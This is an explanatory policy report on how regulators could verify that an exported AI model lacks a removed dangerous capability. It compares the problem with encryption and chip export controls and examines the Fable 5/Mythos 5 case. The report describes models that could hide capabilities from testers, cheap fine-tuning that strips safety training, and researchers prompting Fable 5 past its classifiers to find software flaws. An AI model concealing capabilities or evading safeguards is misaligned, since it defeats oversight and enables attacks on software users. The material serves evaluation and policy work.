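# Verifying that an exported AI model lacks a removed capability

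## What it means for a model to lack a capability

An export version of an AI model is one that a developer makes for foreign customers by removing, blocking or withholding a dangerous capability, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer also has a full version with the capability. Before the sale, the developer tells a regulator that the export version cannot do the dangerous thing, and the regulator has to decide whether to believe it.

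Nobody can tell whether a model has a capability by inspecting its file. A regulator can ask the model to perform a task that requires the capability, but the model may fail for several reasons. It may lack the capability, or it may have the capability but have been trained to refuse. A filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model, or the question may have been poorly written.

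### Where a capability sits and how people draw it out

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights over trillions of words until the model predicts text well. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), most of a model's core knowledge comes from this stage and is hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning is further training on much less data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and decline harmful requests, but anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, for any purpose.

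A model's capability is what a competent person can get it to do, which may be far more than it does for a casual user. Elicitation means closing that gap with better prompts, tools or more training. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built a bug-finding pipeline around a tiny model and recovered all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without their hand-made components, the same model recovered none that a crash test could confirm. They conclude that a developer's own evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, since somebody with a better set-up may get more out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the capability "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

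### Three claims that sound alike

"The export version cannot do X" could mean any of these:

- The model does not do X when asked (the behaviour claim).
- Nobody can make the model do X within a stated budget (the bounded claim).
- The model contains nothing that would help anyone make it do X (the absence claim).

The behaviour claim is the easiest to demonstrate and the least useful to a regulator. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that safety training often suppresses a capability without removing it. An ordinary test would then score the capability as missing. The result also depends on the form of the question. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) edited models to remove geography facts. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the right completion first only 47 to 60 percent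 of the time. Yet when they ranked candidate answers by how strongly the model favoured "Yes" for each one, the true answer ranked first every time.

The behaviour claim is also vague unless the seller specifies who is prompting the model, in what words, and how many times. With those details, it becomes a bounded claim with a very small budget that covers only prompting.

Regulators would like sellers to make the absence claim, but no seller can support it. It is probably false of any model worth buying. A model that reads English and writes code is a better starting point for a hacking assistant than an untrained model, even if its training data contained no exploits. Someone with enough computing power could also train a model from scratch, so, as Proud and Fram note, no change to the weights makes it impossible to recover the capability.

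The absence of a capability is also hard to prove. Mahran (2026) gives a formal argument for this in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. The tester and the model each draw certain distinctions among inputs. If the model misses a distinction that the tester draws, it must give the same reply to two inputs that call for different ones, and a thorough tester will catch it. But if the model draws all of the tester's distinctions and more, it can answer as though the extra ones did not exist, and its replies will exactly match those of a weaker model. Behavioural tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a model can distinguish, but they can set an upper bound only if the tester assumes that the model is cooperating.

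This matters for exports because a seller could train a model to hide a capability during testing. Fine-tuning by the tester is a partial answer because it changes the weights and may remove this behaviour, but Mahran's result still applies if the behaviour survives. The usual argument that a model is incapable of harm, as *Safety Cases* (2024) lays it out, depends partly on the assumption that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever the model can do.

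In exceptional cases, a model's design is enough to show that it lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early text model whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. No equally clear evidence exists for hacking or biology, because a model handles them through the same text and code as everything else.

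### The bounded claim, written out

That leaves the bounded claim, which a checker can test because it describes attempts that somebody could make and because one successful attempt would refute it. To be worth testing, the claim needs five parts, shown here with an invented example.

| Part | What the seller has to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill and background of the people trying | Three engineers who have fine-tuned models before and have no training in hacking |
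| Access | What they hold or can reach | The weights |
| Budget | Computing, data and time | 300 hours on one processor, 5,000 training examples, two weeks |
| Task | What they try to make the model do | Find and exploit flaws in 60 programs that the seller has never seen |
| Score | The level that the model must stay under, and how sure the checker must be | At most 10 percent solved, with 95 percent confidence |

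Proud and Fram write much the same thing as a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} M_f(a(\theta)) \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the reduced model, $a$ is an attack within budget $B$, $M_f$ is the model's score when tested in format $f$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The full version also requires the model to run at the numerical precision used in deployment, because rounding the weights can hide small changes. It also limits the damage to the model's other capabilities, since otherwise a seller could meet the threshold by wrecking the model.

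The "max" matters because the claim covers the best attack that the budget allows, while a checker sees only the best attack that somebody tried. One successful attack disproves the claim. Failed attacks only make it more believable, by an amount that depends on who tried and how hard.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that evaluators match their effort to the attacker. They would use light elicitation if the worry is an amateur, and the full range of tools, prompts and fine-tuning if the worry is a sophisticated group. The paper acknowledges that a state may have a private collection of software flaws that no evaluator can train on, so the state's fine-tuning could work better than the evaluator's. It proposes a cautious threshold as a partial remedy.

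The task used to test for a capability is nearly always a stand-in for the real one. Goemans and colleagues use hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string, and they set the pass mark by how people of different skill levels perform on the same puzzles. This is sensible, but the seller must then justify both the link between the puzzles and real attacks and the choice of answer format. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) found that multiple-choice tests often overstate how well a model has forgotten something because they don't cover free-form answers.

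A model that fails a task 128 times in a row may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of that run of failures is $(1-p)^{128}$, which stays above 5 percent until $p$ reaches about 3/128. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore treats 128 straight failures as compatible with a success rate of up to roughly 2.3 percent. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula that *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses to separate capability from accuracy on a single try. Even at 2.3 percent, a buyer who tries 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

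A good answer among a hundred candidates helps the buyer only if they can recognise it. They can test attack code by running it, but checking a hundred laboratory procedures might be harder than finding an expert.

One stricter standard, given as an example in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), is 99 percent confidence that the success rate on each task is below 0.1 percent. Meeting it takes about 4,600 consecutive failures on each task for every attack the checker wants to rule out. Grading that many attempts is easy for a computer but impractical for human experts.

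### Recovery cost

The same claim can also be expressed as the smallest budget that reaches a fixed score. This budget, called the recovery cost, is the computing, data and skill needed to bring X back to that level. It is often the more informative measure, since a regulator learns more from "a week's work for a graduate student" than from "passed".

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. That experiment removed a habit of refusing, which is easier than restoring lost knowledge. Still, Casper and colleagues warn that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the whole attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think it is unclear how much the need for suitable training data would hinder an attacker. That need might be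 the main obstacle for a subject like virology, but probably not for programming.

The measured cost of recovering a removed capability is the cost of the cheapest attack found so far. Later discoveries can only lower this figure, because the known attack remains available. Once the model's weights have been exported, the seller can do nothing to prevent that.

### Three ways to sell a model

What a buyer can attempt depends first of all on what the buyer receives.

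With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines and the buyer sends requests over a network. The buyer can rephrase requests, retry them, attach tools and build software around the model. Every request passes through the developer, who can log it, screen it with a separate filter, cut off the buyer or quickly repair the model.

Some developers also sell hosted fine-tuning, where the buyer supplies training data and the developer runs the training. This is a much greater vulnerability than it may appear. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and argues on that basis that restricting weights misses the real weakness. That argument is overstated, because the developer can inspect the training data, though imperfectly, and can shut down the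 resulting model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* more accurately treats the problem as common to hosted access and public weights, but far cheaper to exploit, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

Once the developer hands over the weights, the buyer can train the model on anything, edit the weights directly, delete any filter that came in the package and pass the result on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer loses the power to control access, monitor use and roll back a release. The paper is about open weights, which anyone can download. A private sale to one foreign company formally gives access to fewer people, but a contract does not stop copies from spreading. The paper adds that running and altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which keeps casual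 misusers out. That barrier offers less protection in an export case, where the customer may well be a large firm or a government.

The argument a seller can make also depends on the form of sale. Goemans and colleagues distinguish a system that is incapable of X even without safeguards from one that is incapable of X given its safeguards. The seller of a hosted export version can rely on safeguards, provided that they hold and the developer keeps them switched on. A version sold as weights must be incapable of X even after the buyer removes every safeguard they can. The check must also include hostile fine-tuning, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends for the worst-case assessment of open-weight models.

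Developers have six broad ways to produce an export version. Refusal training teaches the finished model to decline requests about X. Classifiers and access limits leave the model unchanged and control its inputs, its outputs and who may use it. Unlearning trains the finished model further to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Data filtering removes material about X before training starts, so the model never learns it. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a model that no longer does X, in the hope that hidden remnants of the capability do not carry over. Developers can also steer what the model learns about X into a removable part during training, then delete that part from the export copy.

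### Two comparisons

In every check, the same people need to test both the export version and the full version on the same tasks, because the export version's score means little by itself. Suppose the export version solves 10 percent of the hacking tasks. If the full version solves 80 percent, the developer has removed something. If the full version solves only 12 percent, the tasks may be so hard that almost any model would score low.

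The attacks need a similar control. Proud and Fram skipped the recovery test for one of their methods because their attacks could not undo even a standard edit, and a weak attack's failure does not show that a capability is gone. Outsiders need the developer's help with all of this because they may have no other way to access the full version.

The other comparison is with what the buyer could get without the exported model. This comparison was central to an export dispute in June 2026. The developer, Anthropic, said that other public models could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the US government. Riegler and colleagues interpret the dispute as a disagreement about how to measure the capability anyone gained, and against what baseline. They describe a severity scale that Anthropic proposed afterwards, which scores a finding at zero if a publicly available tool gets an equivalent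 result under similar conditions.

The comparison is fair only if the rival model gets the same treatment. If the seller promised that the export version would stay under 20 percent, and fine-tuning within the budget raises it from 10 percent to 35, the seller's claim is false. But if the best freely downloadable model reaches 40 percent after the same fine-tuning, the sale has given the buyer nothing new with respect to X. If that model reaches only 5 percent, the sale has given the buyer something new, and would have done so even if fine-tuning had left the export version at 10 percent.

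This baseline changes over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about a year behind closed ones, Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the gap at only several months. These estimates are for general ability, and the gap for a particular X could be wider or narrower. Still, under any of them, a comparison made when the seller applies for a licence could be out of date within the first year of the contract.

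## How export rules treat weakened versions: cryptography, chips and AI models

The US government has twice let companies export weakened versions of products that they could not export at full strength, first with encryption software in the 1990s and later with Nvidia's AI chips for China. Both times, officials could verify the weakening by checking a number. Rules on AI models also use numbers, but most of these measure the model's size or the computing used to train it. Neither changes when a developer removes a dangerous capability, so the developer could remove it completely and still need the same licence.

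### Encryption with 40-bit keys

For most of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In 1992 software publishers negotiated an agreement with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, under which a mass-market program could get quick approval if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered an edition with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else.

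A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. An eavesdropper can always try every possible key. If they can test $r$ keys per second, finding a key of $k$ bits takes on average

$$T = \frac{2^{k-1}}{r}$$

seconds. At a million keys per second, a 40-bit key lasts about six days and a 128-bit key about $5 \times 10^{24}$ years.

A reviewer could easily check key length by reading the program's code. The NSA wanted assurance that the exported program was weak, and a short key provided it because trying every key works against any cipher, however well designed. A 40-bit key therefore set an upper limit on the protection the program could give, but nobody has an equivalent limit for AI models.

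The keys were as weak as the formula implies. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit export cipher in eight days, using about 120 idle workstations. In 1996 a group of cryptographers estimated that a hobbyist with a $400 chip could find such a key in about five hours. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit challenge in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. The weak keys exposed foreign customers to the NSA, as intended, but also to students with access to a computer lab.

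An Australian programmer, Farrell McKay, released Fortify, a free tool that altered Netscape's export browser to use 128-bit keys instead of 40-bit ones, so users could restore strong encryption with one download. Later export editions already contained the strong ciphers, because the government had agreed to let approved banks switch them on for customers abroad. In effect, the 40-bit limit supported only a behaviour claim, that the browser used short keys unless somebody changed it.

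The government dropped most of these limits in January 2000, but many web servers and browsers kept the code for the old export modes. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit it. The first, FREAK, let an attacker between a browser and a website trick them into using a 512-bit RSA export key, which both sides should have refused. Breaking that key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. When the researchers announced the flaw, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

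Logjam, announced two months later, did the same to Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. Many servers shared one 512-bit number, so after a week of preparatory computing, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute. The researchers estimated that this exposed about 7 percent of the million most popular websites.

Most of the people FREAK put at risk in 2015 had never used an export product. They were at risk because the same software contained both weak and strong encryption modes and could be switched between them. Fortify enabled the strong mode in export software, while FREAK forced connections to use the weak one. A developer who builds an export version of an AI model as a setting inside the full version takes a similar risk, because somebody may find a way to change the setting.

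As a legal matter, though, the arrangement did what sellers wanted. Shortening the key moved a program out of the strict licensing regime.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial goods with military uses, began requiring licences to sell the best AI chips to China. The main limit covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links should have made the chips much less useful.

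Nvidia's A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips but the same computing speed for AI work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips, which made up for much of the lost link speed.

BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped link speed and relied mainly on "total processing performance", or TPP, which is roughly

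$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

This brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under a licensing threshold of 2,400.

| Chip | Intended market | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | General | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
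| H100 | General | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | China | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | China | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | General | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but had faster memory. A trained model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer, so memory speed often limits how quickly it runs. The H20 was therefore poor for training but quite good for running models that others had trained. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, and by July it had told the company it would grant them.

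Each time Nvidia met the stated limit, the government decided that the limit was incomplete. The same will probably happen with thresholds for AI models. If regulators set a maximum score on one set of hacking tasks, developers will build models that stay under it, and some of those models will be good at other kinds of hacking tasks.

Since January 15, 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed some license applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The change applies to exports to users in China or Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X, both ordinary products, as examples. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the bureau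 published the rule. Nvidia no longer has to design a special version for China to get case-by-case review.

The rule does require independent testing before shipment. A third-party laboratory must review every shipment, although it may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. It has to confirm that four figures are at or below those in the licence application:

- total processing performance;
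- total memory bandwidth;
- the bandwidth of the links to other chips;
- the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China, or in any other country on a US list of restricted destinations, may control it. It may have no financial stake in the exporter, the customer or any other party, and may gain nothing from the sale except its fee. The exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another laboratory.

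This is the closest existing precedent for an independent check on an export version of an AI system, and a regulator could copy its rules on independence almost word for word. The testing would be harder to copy, because the four figures describe the chip as delivered and the laboratory has no duty to try to raise them. That is reasonable for most hardware, since a buyer cannot add processing units to a finished chip. Limits set in software are less secure. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card that was supposed to be slow at mining cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction. A buyer with a model's weights is much better placed to undo a limit than a buyer with a chip, because fine-tuning is a normal use of a model.

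Passing the laboratory's test is only one condition of a licence. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders and that, for each product, the total processing performance shipped to China and Macau will be at most half of that shipped to US customers. The customer must have procedures to keep out military users, including remote ones. If the customer rents out the chips, BIS also limits where model weights trained on them may go. So BIS did not treat a verified specification as enough to approve a sale, and officials seem unlikely to treat a verified AI model more leniently.

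For chips as for encryption, reducing the measured property can take the product out of the strictest category.

### The US control on closed weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, unless those weights were published. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, so the control would loosen as open models improved.

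In May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so companies never had to comply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded and concludes that officials probably can no longer control models through the list. The threshold is still worth examining because a later administration could revive it and China has proposed the same number.

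Suppose a developer trains a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and then uses unlearning to remove its hacking skills. Unlearning adds a few operations to that total, so the model would have needed the same licence as the full version. Data filtering would not have helped either, unless the developer also trained on much less data overall.

A developer could distil the reduced model into a smaller one, using perhaps $10^{25}$ operations. The smaller model would fall under the threshold unless the regulator also counted the computing that went into the original. The same would be true of a smaller model that had kept every hacking skill.

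Counting operations is practical because a developer knows the rough total before training starts, and a regulator can check it against the number of chips and the length of the run without designing any tests. Key length has similar advantages, and limiting it to 40 bits guaranteed a weak cipher. But a small training run can still produce a harmful model. Riegler and colleagues showed that even a tiny model can find software flaws with the right tools around it. A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations may be serviceable for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but developers get no credit under it for making a model safer.

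### Licences by letter

The Commerce Department can write to a company to require a licence even for an item that isn't on the list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces this power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials may privately tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an activity they think may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. The department has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules.

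In June 2026 the department used such a letter to require a licence before any foreign national could access two of Anthropic's models. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, even though it cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. The letter also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

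A letter is the only US instrument under which removing a capability could directly change the outcome. Officials who worry about a particular skill can withdraw the requirement or grant a licence once they believe the skill is gone, but they can also remain unconvinced. The June letter named two models and set no threshold that a modified version could meet, and a developer who released a reduced version under a new name could receive a second letter. Just Security urged the department to publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would resolve it. With a published standard of that kind, a developer would know what to remove and how much evidence to bring. Without one, the developer has to negotiate in private with officials who can change their minds.

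### Is hosted access an export?

Under these rules, it is unclear whether a developer has exported anything when a model that stays on its computers answers a request from a customer in another country. If the developer hasn't, the rules don't require an export version for customers who use the hosted model.

US regulations define an export partly by territory, as sending an item out of the country. They also recognise a "deemed export", which happens when somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a request does not, for several reasons:

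- BIS explained in 2016 that a glimpse of an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" that does not reveal the technology.
- BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. A user of a hosted model is in much the same position as a cloud customer, and sees none of the weights, the architecture or the source code.
- The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, with difficulty.

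The last of these answers the government's best argument, which is that a foreign laboratory can distil a hosted model by sending it a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. On this view, access to a model is equivalent to a release because it eventually reveals what the model can do. The essay replies that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a controlled release.

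That reply seems right about the current regulations but is less convincing as policy. Distillation transfers useful abilities, and the answers a laboratory collects are the material it needs to train a competing model. Congress or BIS could reasonably decide to control distillation, but they would then need to write a rule for it, perhaps with limits on the volume of requests, instead of stretching a definition written for source code.

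The essay also discusses a suggestion by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop something the regulations already cover. This avoids the dispute over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. According to the essay, however, the June letter was aimed at the models and did not specify any controlled items that their answers would help to build. Answers that nobody has requested also do not yet exist.

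Of these legal theories, only Rozenshtein's depends on what the model can do. If a model cannot produce controlled information about, say, a weapon component, no answer it gives can be an export of that information, so a developer who had removed the relevant knowledge would have a real defence. That defence would fail if access to the model were itself the export, because a foreign customer has access to a reduced model in the same way as to a full one.

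The government might look outside the export regulations for authority to restrict a service. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the emergency-powers statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and sanctions law has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. One company challenged the June order in court on June 23, 2026, partly by arguing that a model and its answers are informational materials.

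### China's Announcement No. 48

China has taken a clearer position on hosted access. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, in which they proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Exporters may not sell prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence to sell restricted ones.

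A Chinese magazine article by 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the proposed limits for large models. The core technology of a model is restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

- Training took at least $10^{26}$ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- Its capability is at a world-leading level, which means a place in the top ten.

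Removing a capability doesn't change the result of the first test, for the same reason as under 4E091. It usually doesn't change the result of the second either, because unlearning changes the parameters' values but not their number. A developer could get under the limit by deleting parameters or distilling the model into a smaller one, but again the smaller model would qualify whether or not it could hack.

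The third test does concern capability, but only general capability. A model that lost its knowledge of virology would probably keep its place in a ranking based on mathematics, programming and conversation. To push it out of the top ten, its developer would have to damage the abilities that customers pay for. Waiting might work better, because a model's rank falls as rivals release stronger ones. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer session published by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, the ministry also promises to take technologies off the list when they are no longer advanced.

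荣 gives examples of how the tests would sort existing models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is under the second test's limit, but the third test covers it because it ranks in the top ten.

The draft has other tests based on training data. It would restrict models that provide services after training on data China classes as "important", and prohibit those trained on "core" data, a more sensitive class. A developer could avoid both rules by leaving such data out of training. Removing what a model had learned from the data would not obviously help, since the tests concern what the model was trained on.

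The tests for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, come much closer to measuring a skill. 荣 reports several of these tests. One covers agents that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing up the work and 90 percent success on the subtasks. Others cover coordinating at least 60 agents at once, and using at least 200 outside tools with 90 percent accuracy in choosing among them. A developer could in principle weaken an agent so that the first test no longer covers it. The regulator would then face all the difficulties of a bounded claim, since a buyer might raise the agent's success rate from 85 to 90 percent with better prompts.

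Two more entries concern hacking. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code among the prohibited technologies, and the use of AI to help find software flaws among the restricted ones. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups.

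Under these entries, removing a capability might well change how a model is classified. If the prohibition covers a general model that can write malicious code, a developer who removed that skill but kept the ability to find flaws would move the model from the prohibited group to the restricted one. Removing both skills would free it from both entries, although a very large model would still need a licence because of its size. But the prohibition might apply only to tools built to write malicious code, in which case it never covered general models and a developer would gain nothing by removing the skill. The ministry's summary gives no numerical threshold for either entry, whereas a restricted entry on polysilicon production starts at 30,000 tonnes a year for a single line. A seller would need to know how much malicious code a model can write, and of what quality, before the prohibition applies.

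The spokesperson said the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model abroad counts as an export, but offering it through a programming interface, app, website or subscription service does not. Putting a lightweight version on a user's own device does not count either. A company that installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad can get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment and exclude access through programming interfaces.

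A foreign customer could therefore use the full version of a restricted Chinese model over a network without an export licence, while a customer wanting the weights of a reduced version might need one. That makes some sense, because a developer can cut off a hosted customer but cannot recall a file. But if a hosted model writes working malicious code for a foreign customer, that customer still has the code. The spokesperson's assurance was about restricted models, so it does not show how the ministry would treat a hosted service built on a prohibited technology.

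Open models get even lighter treatment. The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and 谢 and 黄 report that new open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, approved almost as soon as the developer files. A Chinese company could therefore publish a full model more easily than it could sell a weakened one to a single foreign firm. The American entry 4E091 had a similar gap because it excluded published weights. Both governments had reasons to protect open research, but lighter rules for open models are counterproductive if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

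China's draft controls are only partly about danger. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state-media report, also spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the deal. A government that wants to keep its best engineering at home has little reason to relax controls on a model because it can no longer hack.

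The public could comment on the draft until November 15, 2026. The Ministry of Commerce does not appear to have issued a final catalogue as of early December, so the thresholds could still change. In the meantime, it requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreign party, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The main details they must supply are the identities of the two parties, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. A company selling a reduced model would fill in the same form as one selling the full version, and the announcement does not require either to submit test results.

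## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model sold with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking and dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards switched off, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release, the two have the same weights. Three days after the release, the US government restricted both products because it believed researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

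Americans got the same Fable 5 as everyone else, so it was not strictly an export version. But Anthropic said publicly that ordinary users could not access a dangerous capability, and the government had to decide whether that was true.

### From release to suspension and back

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyberdefenders, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the launch post for the June models, Anthropic said its new safeguards were robust enough for a general release.

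Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone.

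On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

### How the guarded version works

Anthropic trained the underlying model to decline dangerous requests, then built a two-stage screening system around it. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is itself a language model. If the two together classify a conversation as harmful, the system stops Fable 5 from answering. On most interfaces, the request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8,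 an older and weaker model, and the user gets a notice.

Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days. Its staff can use these records to look for attacks spread over many requests and to retrain the classifiers.

Much of cybersecurity is dual-use, so the company had to choose what to block. In a later post on the safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
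- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or breaking into a network during an authorised test. The classifiers should block these too, because Anthropic can't yet tell who has permission to do such work.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available models can also find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches. The classifiers should allow these, but sometimes block them by mistake.

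Because any classifier will make some mistakes, Anthropic set its classifiers to block a request unless it looks very clearly safe. This blocks many requests that the company believes are harmless, but lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic calls these harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against weak attacks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic believes Amazon's researchers got only that far.

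None of these safeguards removed anything from the weights. Both products have the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model, so the differences between them are all outside the weights. A buyer who held the weights could run them without the probe, the second classifier, the fallback or the records. Only the trained refusals would remain, and fine-tuning can undo those cheaply. The claim that Fable 5 won't give users Mythos 5's hacking skills therefore holds only while the developer, or a cloud company working with it, hosts the model.

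### What the safeguards withhold

Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so the gap between that model and Mythos 5 roughly measures what Fable 5's users lose. Anthropic tested both models on four sets of hacking tasks.

| Test | Task | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw without clues and gain at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
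| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks (share of 16 steps reached) | 78% | 40% |
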